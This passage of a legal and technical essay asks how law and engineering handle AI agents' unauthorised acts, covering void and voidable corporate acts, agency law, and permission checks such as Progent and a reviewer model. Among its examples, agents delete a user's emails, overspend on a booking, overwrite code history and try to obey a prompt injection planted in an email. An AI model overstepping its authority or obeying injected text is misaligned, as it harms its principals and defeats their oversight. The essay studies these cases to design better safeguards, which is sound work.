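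The court refused by six votes to one. Lord Phillips reasoned that quashing the orders "will not alter the position in law", because they had never been valid. A suspension would only give the impression that the freeze was still in force, and he did not think a court should obscure the effect of its judgment. Lord Hope dissented and would have allowed the delay. Within a week Parliament had passed an emergency Act that treated the orders as valid, including for the past.

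If an unlawful order never had any effect, there is nothing to suspend. But the freeze survived anyway, and Parliament decided how long the invalid orders should last. This had a constitutional advantage, since elected members took responsibility for a measure the Treasury had imposed alone. However, few cases are urgent enough for Parliament to legislate in a week.

Parliament later gave judges the power themselves through the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022. A court in England and Wales that quashes an official act may now postpone the quashing, or remove or limit its effect on the past. To the extent that the court upholds the act, everyone must treat the act as if its validity had always been "unimpaired". The court must consider, among other things, the people who would benefit from quashing and the people who relied on the act. The government's original bill included a presumption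 in favour of using these powers whenever they offered adequate redress, but Parliament removed it.

Suppose a council has charged an unlawful fee since January, and a court rules against it in June. If the court suspends the quashing until September, residents must keep paying until then. Once the quashing takes effect, it can still apply from January, so residents may be able to recover their money. If the court also limits the quashing to the future, the council can keep what it collected. The resident who brought the case may then win but receive no refund, an outcome the Austrian rule would usually have prevented.

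Suspension could help a company that discovers an agent has set hundreds of customers' prices without authority. The company could end the prices on a fixed date and honour the sales already made. Cancelling the prices from the start would punish customers who had no reason to suspect that the agent lacked authority.

### Company law's retreat from nullity

The UK has reversed the result in Ashbury by statute. Under section 39 of the Companies Act 2006, nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution denied it the capacity to act, so the carriage company's Belgian railway contract would bind it if made today.

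Section 40 deals with limits on directors' powers. Suppose a company's articles forbid its directors to borrow more than £1 million without a shareholder vote, and they borrow £2 million. A bank that dealt with the company in good faith can enforce the loan. It does not have to check the articles, and the law presumes its good faith unless someone proves otherwise. Knowing that the directors were exceeding their powers is not enough by itself to show bad faith. A shareholder can sue to stop the directors only before the company has committed itself, but the directors remain liable to the company afterwards.

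These sections remove limits that come from the company's constitution, but an AI agent's limits usually come from its instructions. The sections therefore do not protect everyone who deals with a company's agent. If the board has authorised an agent to buy paper and it buys a lorry, section 40 does not determine whether the seller has a contract.

Delaware dealt with the problem from the company's side. Suppose a board issues shares without a valid vote. The holders help elect the next directors, who then approve a merger. The original flaw now threatens the validity of the shares, the election and the merger. Vice Chancellor Laster calls this a domino effect in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026). For a long time judges could not cure the flaw. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1991 that a court cannot "imbue void stock with the attributes of valid shares".

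Sections 204 and 205 of Delaware's corporation statute, in force since 2014, give two ways to repair such an act. Under section 204, the board ratifies the act by a resolution that states what the act was, when it happened and what was wrong with its authorisation. Shareholders must also approve if the act needed their vote. The act then counts as valid from its original date, and anyone who wants to challenge the ratification generally has 120 days to sue. Under section 205, the company and certain others, including its directors and shareholders, can ask the Court of Chancery to validate the act. The judge may consider whether the company had treated the act as valid and who would be harmed by validating it or refusing to.

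As LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) points out, both sections require an act that the company actually attempted. The act must also have been within a corporation's power. An equivalent for AI agents would need a record detailed enough to identify each act, so a manager could not validate an agent's purchases by approving "whatever it did last month".

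### Moelis and the nine-year delay

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court went further and narrowed the class of corporate acts that count as void. The case concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank that its founder, Ken Moelis, took public in 2014. He had about 96.8 percent of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The bank also signed an agreement that barred the board from making eighteen kinds of decision without prior consent from an entity he controlled. These included borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, paying most dividends and changing the company's name.

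Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, the board manages the company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Moelis had put his veto rights in a contract separate from the charter. The West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund, which bought shares in November 2014, sued in March 2023 and argued that the contract was invalid as written.

The trial judge, Laster, had argued unsuccessfully in Holifield that fewer acts should be incurably void. In February 2024 he held that many of the provisions violated section 141(a) and were void. The company had objected that the fund sued far too late, but delay is no defence when an act is void. He later awarded the fund's lawyers $6 million.

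The legislature responded before the Supreme Court decided the appeal. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* explains that a new section 122(18), in effect since August 1, 2024, lets companies make such agreements if their charters could lawfully contain the same terms. The section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the court had to decide the case under the old law.

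On January 20, 2026, the court unanimously ruled for the company without deciding whether the agreement broke section 141(a). Justice Traynor wrote that even if it did, the agreement was only voidable. To prove it void, the fund had to show that "there are no lawful means" by which the company could have achieved the arrangement. The fund failed because the company could have put the same rights in its charter.

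Traynor drew the test from Nevins v. Bryan, a 2005 case in which a company elected directors at a meeting called with two days' notice instead of the required ten. The company could have held the same vote with proper notice, so the election was voidable. Laster welcomes the rule but considers Nevins a weak foundation for one so broad, because people can always waive their right to notice and the company had broken only its bylaws, not a statute.

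Since the agreement was only voidable, the company could rely on laches, a defence against claimants who delay unreasonably. The court took three years as its guide, the time limit for a comparable legal claim. The fund argued that its claim was still timely because the agreement broke the law for as long as it was in force. According to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, the court answered that the only alleged wrong was signing the agreement, even though its effects continued. The three years therefore began in 2014. The fund was six years late with no excuse, and the court presumed that the delay had harmed the company. The court reversed the judgment and, with it, the $6 million award.

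This time limit applies to a facial challenge, a claim that the agreement is invalid as written. The law firm Cooley notes that shareholders can still bring as-applied challenges after the three years. For example, if the founder used his veto in 2027 to block a merger that the board wanted, a shareholder could challenge that veto. Someone who bought shares in 2018 would have lost the facial challenge before owning any. That seems hard on later investors, but they could have read the agreement before buying, and they can still object to what the founder does with it.

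Some observers suspected that the court was thinking of companies threatening to leave Delaware. Charles Elson, a corporate governance scholar, told Bloomberg Government that the court was "under huge pressure" (*Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*). The ruling also leaves some uncertainty, for example about bylaws on how early shareholders must announce rival board candidates. *How Moelis' Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) discusses these bylaws.

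In Dollens, the change allowed a court to approve a settlement. Shareholders had challenged a similar agreement at Goosehead Insurance, and in February 2024 the parties asked Laster to approve a settlement that narrowed the founders' rights. He hesitated because, if the remaining provisions were void, not even a court could approve them. After Moelis he could treat the provisions as "provisionally effective", and he approved the settlement in June 2026.

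The Moelis test extends easily to AI agents. An agent's act would be voidable if the principal could lawfully have authorised it by any route, and void otherwise. Emily could have told her agent to delete the promotional emails, so the deletions would be voidable. Nobody at a company can lawfully authorise a bribe, so an agent's agreement to pay one would be void.

However, the test makes almost every out-of-scope act voidable, because a principal can authorise almost anything legal. It also depends only on whether there was a lawful way to do the act, not on whether anyone would have used it. Moelis controlled nearly all the votes and could probably have got his charter provisions adopted, but Emily might have refused to let her agent delete anything. Treating the deletion as voidable is fair to her only if she has a real opportunity to object.

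### What the view needs in order to work

To object, she first needs someone who can hear the objection. Courts can do this for disputes over an investment bank's governance, but no court will hear a case about a few deleted promotions, and most disputes over an agent's acts will be too small or too urgent for one. A company could appoint a reviewer who can read an agent's logs and cancel its orders. The reviewer should not be another agent that takes its instructions from the same conversation, since it might share the first agent's mistake about what the principal wanted.

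The rules must also settle who has standing to challenge an agent's act, a question the court in Moelis did not need to decide for the pension fund. If anyone may challenge an agent's contract, a supplier can use the agent's lack of authority to escape a bad bargain, as Pullman did. Section 41 of the UK Companies Act avoids this for deals between a company and one of its own directors. If such a deal exceeds the board's powers under the company's constitution, it is voidable only at the company's request. Limiting challenges to the principal would suit most purchases, but it would work poorly when an agent has opened a colleague's salary file, because the colleague has more reason to complain than the employer.

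A deadline for objecting protects people who need to know whether an act will stand, but its fairness depends on when the period starts. In Moelis, the period ran from the signing of an agreement that the company had disclosed to investors. If it ran from each of an agent's tool calls, the principal could lose the right to object before learning of the act. It would be fairer to start the period when the principal receives a report that identifies the act. The period could then be short, perhaps a few weeks for an ordinary purchase, so that suppliers would not have to wait three years.

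Finally, the view needs a rule for people who dealt with the agent in good faith. Suppose an agent sells a company's van for a fair price to a buyer who had no reason to doubt its authority. Buyers will not trust agents if the company can always cancel such a sale, but letting the buyer keep the van leaves the company with the loss. When directors exceed their powers, section 40 leaves the company free to claim against them. An AI agent has no money to pay a claim, so the company can recover its loss only if the agent's developer or the person who deployed it is liable.

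## The view that agency law already covers unauthorised acts by AI agents

If a human sales manager had sold the company's van without permission, it is fairly clear that a buyer with good reason to think the manager was allowed to sell vans would keep it. The company would have a claim against the manager. These rules come from agency law, which governs people who act for others. Agency law suits ordinary delegations like Emily's better than ultra vires does, because it has never required a statute or a registered charter.

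The Restatement (Third) of Agency defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A court that applies ultra vires mainly checks whether an act was within the powers granted. A court that applies agency law also considers the outsider who dealt with the agent, and often decides the case on what that outsider could see.

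### A $100 limit and a $150 courier

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it is urgent and must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant could send it for $75, $100 or $150, and chooses the most expensive service.

An agent has actual authority to do whatever it reasonably believes the principal wants. This includes implied authority to take steps the principal never mentioned. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to spend $150, because the boss stressed the deadline and set no price limit. An assistant who had paid the courier personally could claim the money back.

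Suppose the boss had added, "Don't spend more than $100." The $150 booking would then be outside the assistant's actual authority. It would also be outside an AI agent's authority if the boss had given the agent the same instruction.

The boss's firm may still owe the courier $150 because of apparent authority. This exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone is authorised to act for the principal. The agent's own assurances are not enough. If the firm opened an account with the courier, let the assistant use it and paid the last twenty bills without complaint, the courier could reasonably assume that the next booking was authorised. The courier never heard about the $100 limit, so the limit does not affect it. If the firm had told the courier in writing that it would pay at most $100 for any package, the courier could not claim to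 have been misled.

An AI agent would probably book through the courier's website, using the firm's stored login. A court could treat the firm's decision to give the agent that login as the conduct that created apparent authority. Access to a company account can be strong evidence of what the company led a supplier to believe, whereas access to Emily's mailbox is weak evidence of what she wanted done that day.

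Agency law gives different results from ultra vires. Suppose the courier has delivered the document and the firm refuses to pay. Under the strict view, the courier would get at most the value of the delivery, while under the rival view the firm would have to pay $150 unless it got the booking set aside. Under agency law, the firm owes $150 and has no right to cancel if the courier relied on a reasonable belief that the agent had authority. If the courier had no good reason to believe this, the firm owes nothing under the contract unless it ratifies the booking, and it does not need a court to annul the booking.

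Agency law can therefore leave an outsider as badly off as Ashbury did, but only if the outsider had no reasonable basis for believing the agent was authorised. Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects other outsiders because principals would otherwise keep the profitable unauthorised deals and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with an agent.

Apparent authority can determine who pays for a delivery, but it does not apply where no third party relied on the agent's act. When Emily's agent deleted her promotional emails, no supplier or customer changed position because of it. Any remaining dispute is between Emily and whoever supplied the agent.

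### What a principal can approve afterwards

If the courier cannot show apparent authority, the firm can still keep the deal by ratifying the booking. It must then accept the whole contract, so it cannot approve the overnight delivery and pay only $100 for it.

Under the Restatement, an outsider who withdraws before the principal ratifies is not bound by the deal. English law has been less generous to outsiders. In Bolton Partners v Lambert (1889), a company's managing director accepted Lambert's offer without authority, Lambert withdrew the offer, and the company then ratified the acceptance. The Court of Appeal held Lambert to the contract. That rule lets a principal wait to see whether a bargain turns out well before ratifying it. The American rule is better for AI agents because they can place many speculative orders before anyone reviews them.

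In the English case Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant (1901), a merchant called Roberts had the firm's permission to buy wheat up to a certain price. He paid more, and bought it in his own name without telling the seller that he was also buying for Keighley, Maxsted. The firm agreed to the purchase the next day but later refused to take the wheat. The House of Lords held that the firm was not liable, because a principal cannot ratify a contract that the agent never claimed to make on anyone else's behalf.

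The Restatement does not require this, but the case raises a difficult question about AI agents that work through their principal's browser. The seller sees an order from Emily's account and may not know that an agent placed it. A court might then skip ratification and ask whether Emily is responsible for orders placed with her login.

It is also easy to get approval from someone who has not checked what they are approving. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on how far agency law fits AI systems, warns that providers can make users approve an agent's actions after the fact, so that a harmful result looks like the user's own decision. A click should not ratify the extra $50 if the agent's report described the courier booking only as "document sent", just as Emily could not ratify deletions that her agent had left out of its report. But a court may hold a principal to an approval if the principal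 had reason to investigate and chose not to. The firm would therefore be in a much weaker position if it had approved a list that showed the $150 price.

### The agent who should have paid

A human assistant who ignores the limit may have to bear the loss. If apparent authority obliges the firm to pay the courier $150, the firm can seek the extra $50 from the assistant. If the firm is not liable, the courier can sue the assistant instead.

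The classic case for that second claim is Collen v Wright (1857). Wright, a land agent, agreed on an owner's behalf to lease a farm to Collen for twelve and a half years. He honestly believed that he had authority, but the owner had not authorised such a lease and refused to grant it. Collen recovered his losses from Wright's estate, because someone who claims authority to act for another impliedly promises that they have it. American law has the same rule, unless the outsider knew that the agent lacked authority or the agent made clear that they were not promising to have it.

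Desai and Riedl note that a human agent who exceeds their authority can also lose accrued pay and the right to reimbursement, and in bad cases face punitive damages or criminal penalties. An agent who conceals the existence of a principal becomes a party to the contract, because the outsider could judge only the agent's credit.

None of these rules gets the supplier paid when the agent is software. If the firm is not liable and the AI agent owns nothing, a courier that delivered the document has no contract claim against either of them. It must claim against the company that built or supplied the agent, or seek only the value of the delivery. Courts may therefore find apparent authority more readily than they would for a human agent, to avoid leaving an innocent supplier unpaid. That would be reasonable for routine purchases, because the firm chose to use the agent and could have limited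 its spending, for example with a $100 prepaid card, whereas the courier could do very little to prevent the loss.

### What Kolt and Desai and Riedl want from agency law

The most careful advocates do not claim that AI agents are agents in law. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt uses agency law to identify what goes wrong when people delegate, and disclaims any direct legal application to AI. Desai and Riedl accept its guidance "only by analogy", but disagree with Kolt about what to take from it.

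Kolt thinks the useful lesson about authority is that instructions always need interpretation. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise. A human agent would sometimes have to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they seek clarification more often.

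That would help with the courier if, say, the $100 service had sold out. The agent could report that only the $150 service would meet the deadline and ask what to do. But answering takes the principal's time. Someone who must answer a question about every purchase might as well make the purchases themselves, and agency law has no formula for how often an agent should ask.

Kolt also draws on the rules about harm to outsiders. A principal is liable for wrongs that it authorised or ratified, and for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. A similar rule could make a company liable for deploying an agent that it had not tested. But agency law generally makes a principal's liability depend on control, and Kolt quotes a warning that companies could then escape liability by not controlling their AI agents. The Restatement also limits liability for careless supervision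 to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

His main reservation is that agency law disciplines people who care about money and reputation, and an AI agent need not care about either. A developer could try to build an agent that valued its own bank balance, but the agent would then have a reason to favour itself over its principal, which is the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Many failures also have nothing to do with motive. An agent that misreads a price needs better training or a stricter check, because the threat of a penalty would not improve its reading.

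Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting outsiders, and argue that online commerce already protects both. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other and have driven the price of the cheapest copy of a relevant book up to $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, but the historian's card company declines the payment.

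The safeguard works here because the price is absurdly high. A card with a $5,000 limit would not stop a $150 courier booking, and neither would the bank alert for payments above $250 that they suggest elsewhere. Most unauthorised purchases are likely to be small enough to get through. A card limit restricts what the agent can spend, which matches what it is authorised to spend only if the principal sets the limit to the amount they have approved.

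Desai and Riedl also point to chargebacks, in which a card company reverses a payment after the customer disputes it. A chargeback could return the firm's $150, but the courier would already have driven through the night. Whether the courier deserves to lose the fee depends on what it reasonably believed about the agent's authority, and the payment can be reversed without resolving that question.

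Desai and Riedl's more promising idea is for an agent to explain what it plans to do, and why, before it takes an irreversible step. An agent that reported "I plan to use the $150 service because you said this was urgent" would give the boss a chance to mention the $100 limit, and would leave a record of how it had understood the instruction. They caution that such explanations may not match how the model reached its decision, so the record would be better evidence of what the boss knew than of why the agent acted.

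### Whose agent is it?

*Agents Aren't Agents* makes the strongest case against borrowing these rules. An AI agent cannot hold property, lose a licence or make the agreement that an agency relationship depends on. Several parties also control what it does. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a developer adds instructions that the user never sees, all before the user types a request. A human agent owes undivided loyalty to one principal unless everyone concerned agrees otherwise. The paper argues that an AI agent cannot give that loyalty, and that one that obeyed its user in everything would help with fraud on request.

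The paper's examples show how easily people can mistake whose agent they are using. If a traveller tells an airline's AI agent to find a seat for under $300, the traveller is at best a third party to the transaction, because the agent acts for the airline. If an author uses a literary agency that pitches manuscripts with AI, the agency, not the AI, is the author's legal agent. The AI cannot be a sub-agent either, because a sub-agent must answer personally to the author and put the author's interests above those of the agency that appointed it.

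Desai and Riedl share the worry about loyalty. They cite the February 2025 version of OpenAI's specification for its models, which ranked the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. They imagine a user who allows an agent to spend up to $450 on a record player. The agent pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300, because the agent's provider earns a commission from the more expensive shop. Agency law has an advantage over a simple check of permissions here, because the duty of loyalty forbids the purchase even though it is within the user's price limit.

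Someone still has to owe that duty, and *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the provider should be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its AI does. It rejects a compromise based on the rule that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. That rule can excuse an employer when an employee was acting for private purposes (a "frolic of their own"), but an AI agent has no private purposes. The paper would therefore treat every malfunction as occurring in the course of the AI's work.

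Providers can weaken this solution through their contracts. Courts generally let a principal agree to reduce an agent's duties, and most users accept terms of service without reading or negotiating them. But some professions have duties that no contract can remove. California, for example, licenses talent agents and forbids them to split fees with employers. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that no such law covers managing someone's email, so Emily might find that she had signed away most of her claim.

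*AI Agents are not ready* extends the objection to the duties of disclosure, care and obedience, and traces the failures to the way AI agents work. These arguments show that an AI agent can't owe duties to its principal. They are much weaker against the rules that make a principal liable to third parties, because they don't show that a principal who equips an AI agent to place orders should be free to refuse to pay for the orders.

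The common law has never required an agent to be able to pay. A child can act as an agent in deals that would not bind the child personally, so if a ten-year-old buys milk on a parent's account with permission, the parent owes the shop. Apparent authority depends on the principal's conduct and the outsider's belief, and neither changes much when the buyer is a program. The Restatement requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity, so a court would have to extend apparent authority to programs by analogy, but the reasons for the rule would still apply.

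### When one agent appoints another

AI agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. According to Kolt, a human agent can normally appoint a sub-agent only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

Suppose the firm's AI agent passes the courier booking to a second agent and leaves out the $100 limit. The second agent books the $150 service as requested. The booking is still unauthorised, because the first agent could not pass on more authority than it had. If both agents were human, the firm could hold the first one responsible for omitting the limit. With two AI agents, the firm can use the same rule to identify which agent made the mistake, but it cannot hold that agent liable.

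Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal. Reporting to both is safer for ratification, because if the first agent summarises the sub-agent's work and leaves out the price, the principal can approve the booking without learning that it broke the limit.

### Where the law stands

Legislators and courts have so far reached many of the same results as agency law without calling AI systems agents. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its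 own actions".

The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, rejected the argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. An airline is responsible for what its website tells customers, whether on a fixed page or through a chatbot. The defence was odd even if its premise is accepted, because an agent's statements can make a principal liable. Desai and Riedl expect more companies to try this defence if courts start to treat software as an independent actor. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a false statement, so it didn't settle when an AI agent's unauthorised purchase binds its user.

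A California statute, AB 316, has barred a similar defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The statute has no rule for dividing the loss between developer and user, or for deciding whether an agent's order forms a contract.

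Amazon's suit against Perplexity concerns a different kind of permission, that of the website's owner. Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon objected that Perplexity was concealing that an AI agent was at work. In March 2026 a federal trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and the dispute went on to the Ninth Circuit. A shopper who can authorise an agent to spend their money cannot necessarily authorise it to use a site whose owner has refused it access. The injunction concerns access, so it does not settle whether a purchase that Comet made against a shopper's instructions would bind the shopper.

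The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to adopt, addressed unexpected purchases more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The model law treats the system as a tool, so it doesn't matter whether the system consented to act for anyone or could pay damages.

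Article 8 makes an exception for unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on the action if the user "could not reasonably have expected" it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The $24 million book would probably meet both conditions, since no ordinary historian expects to buy one at that price and the seller should know that. The $150 courier booking would not, because nothing about it would alert the courier to a mistake.

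That is close to the result under apparent authority, and it has the same weakness for the principal. The firm's $100 limit does not protect it unless the courier had some way to discover the limit. The first condition may also become harder to meet as more people learn that AI agents exceed their instructions, because users will then be less able to claim that they could not reasonably have expected an overspend.

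## The view that out-of-scope acts should be blocked, not annulled

Suppose the firm had entered its $100 limit in a program that checks the agent's requests before they reach the courier's website. The program would have blocked the $150 booking, and the courier would not have set out. The firm and the courier would have nothing to argue about, and nobody would need to work out what the courier reasonably believed about the agent's authority.

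Many security engineers favour blocking because a refused tool call leaves no effects to undo. A refused call comes much closer to never having happened than the Pullman lease did, since calling the lease void could not separate the sleeping cars from Pullman's fleet. The refusal can still do harm, because here the document would miss its nine o'clock deadline unless the agent chose a cheaper service or asked the boss for more money.

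### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. Engineers usually pair it with complete mediation, which means checking every protected operation, not just the first. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* why agents make both harder to apply. An agent chooses its own route to a goal, and different routes need different permissions. An assistant preparing a report from confidential records may need only to read them, but if it chooses to process them with an online service, it also discloses them to another company.

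Most permissions under OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program use an account held with another, are too coarse for this, as Gmail's scopes are. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". A permission to make transfers would allow far more than that, and no fixed permission could specify the right amount, because it depends on the balance. The paper proposes treating the request itself as the authorisation, which would cover only the steps the task needs and lapse when the task ended.

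Someone or something must still translate the request into limits. Surapani and colleagues point out that "triage these tickets" expresses a goal. A computer can enforce the request only once it has a list of permitted operations, objects and recipients, and a time limit.

A policy check is a program that applies such a list. It sits between the model and its tools and receives each call before the server carries it out. Ordinary code can compare the tool's name and arguments, such as an amount and a payee, with a set of rules, and will give the same result for the same call however the model arrived at it.

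### How Progent checks a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system of this kind. Each rule in a Progent policy names a tool, either allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. A rule can also specify what happens after a refusal: Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message so that the agent can try something else. When the agent makes a call, Progent does the following:

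1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the rules that forbid something. If one applies, Progent blocks the call and follows that rule's instruction for refusals.
3. It tests the rules that allow something. If one applies, the call goes ahead unchanged.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

Users rarely want to write new rules for every task, so a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's weekly to-do email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes allowing the agent to read email and post to Slack, which needs approval because it gives the agent more power. Once the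 agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This change takes effect automatically because it reduces the agent's power.

One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as the user wanted.

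Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, rather than a language model to decide whether a policy change adds power. A change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same. This check applies to agents, as a matter of logic, Lord Cairns's rule in Ashbury that a company cannot enlarge its own powers.

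Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks. In these tests the software automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user, so the results mainly show that a language model can draft good rules. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to review.

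Emily's case was different because her agent exceeded her request without being attacked. Progent would have saved her emails only if the model that drafted the policy had interpreted "suggest" more accurately than the agent did. If that model had also interpreted her request as permission to tidy up, its policy would have allowed the deletions.

### A policy for paying invoices

The same kind of rules would suit a small firm whose agent reads invoices and pays two regular suppliers, Ashdown Paper and Bell Couriers. Its policy might be:

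1. Forbid a payment to anyone except Ashdown Paper or Bell Couriers. Tell the agent that the payee is not approved.
2. Forbid a payment of more than $1,000. Ask the manager what to do.
3. Allow a payment of $1,000 or less to Ashdown Paper or Bell Couriers.
4. Allow the agent to read invoices.

The agent first tries to pay Bell Couriers $150. The first two rules don't apply and the third does, so the payment goes out. It then tries to pay $90 to a printing company the firm has never used. Rule 1 blocks the payment, and the agent can report that it has an invoice from an unapproved supplier. Finally, it tries to pay Ashdown Paper $2,400. Rule 2 holds the payment and refers it to the manager.

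If she approves, she authorises the payment before it happens, so the firm has nothing to ratify. If the agent tries to delete an invoice, the software blocks the call because no rule allows it, even though nobody thought to forbid it.

### Matching access to the task

El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, put the check earlier, when the agent asks for access. A trusted intermediary records the user's request before the agent receives it. When the agent asks to use certain tools, the intermediary forwards that request to an authorisation server. A language model on the server compares the tools with what the user wanted, and the server issues a credential only for those that fit, with permission ending when the task does.

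In one of their examples, a user wants a list of the search services in a cloud account. The agent asks for permission to list them and also to list the user's cloud subscriptions. An ordinary server would grant both if its standing rules allowed them, because it doesn't receive the user's request. The new server is supposed to grant only the first.

To test this, the researchers generated tasks that needed one, two or three tools and mixed suitable requests for access with unsuitable ones. The model judged 96% of requests correctly for one-tool tasks, 86% for two-tool tasks and 72% for three-tool tasks. Most of the decline came from refusing tools that the agent needed. A task can fail if the server refuses even one of them, so the risk of failure grows with the number of tools, and the false negative rate for three-tool tasks reached 78%. Accuracy on three-tool tasks was higher, at 82%,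 on a public dataset whose tasks described their steps more explicitly.

The experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better. But better models will not entirely eliminate the pattern, because people leave out steps when they ask for something. A server that grants only what they plainly asked for will sometimes withhold permissions the job requires.

### When users write the rules

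A principal could avoid this guesswork by setting the limits personally. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well that works for people outside the software industry. The experiment took place in August 2026, and the analysis covered 113 people in the United States. They supervised an imaginary assistant through one of three systems:

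- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people used a system in which a model let some actions through and referred the rest to them.
- 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting out email and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks: the assistant tried to phone the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions and private messages, and announce the trip publicly.

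The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest of these seven actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those with the automated filter. After adjustment, the gaps were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points, but only the first remained statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the required actions through and felt about equally in control.

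The rules did little because most of them deferred the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the system asked them about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and no required ones, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

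People in the other two groups approved only 40% and 46% of the same actions. Some of that difference may be due to selection, because anyone who chose "never" no longer received a prompt, but selection does not explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group, which could also have distorted the comparison, but the result was similar among those who joined earlier. No real money or messages were at stake in the simulation, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be at home.

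These approvals are also hard to count as failures in law, because a user who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and agrees has authorised the purchase, even if it wasn't part of the original task. Many participants may have wanted the lounge. All 31 rule-writers who were asked about phoning the airport agreed to it, and the call seems harmless. The experiment is better evidence that "ask" is a weak limit than that people lost control of the assistant.

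### When another model approves

Developers have begun to replace many of these prompts with a second model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which file reads and edits within the project go ahead without review, and a separate model judges riskier actions before they run. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions.

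Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go. The 17% is the most relevant figure for out-of-scope acts, although 52 cases are too few to make it precise.

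In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Agency law would treat this as a question of implied authority, and in these cases the reviewer inferred more authority than the user had given.

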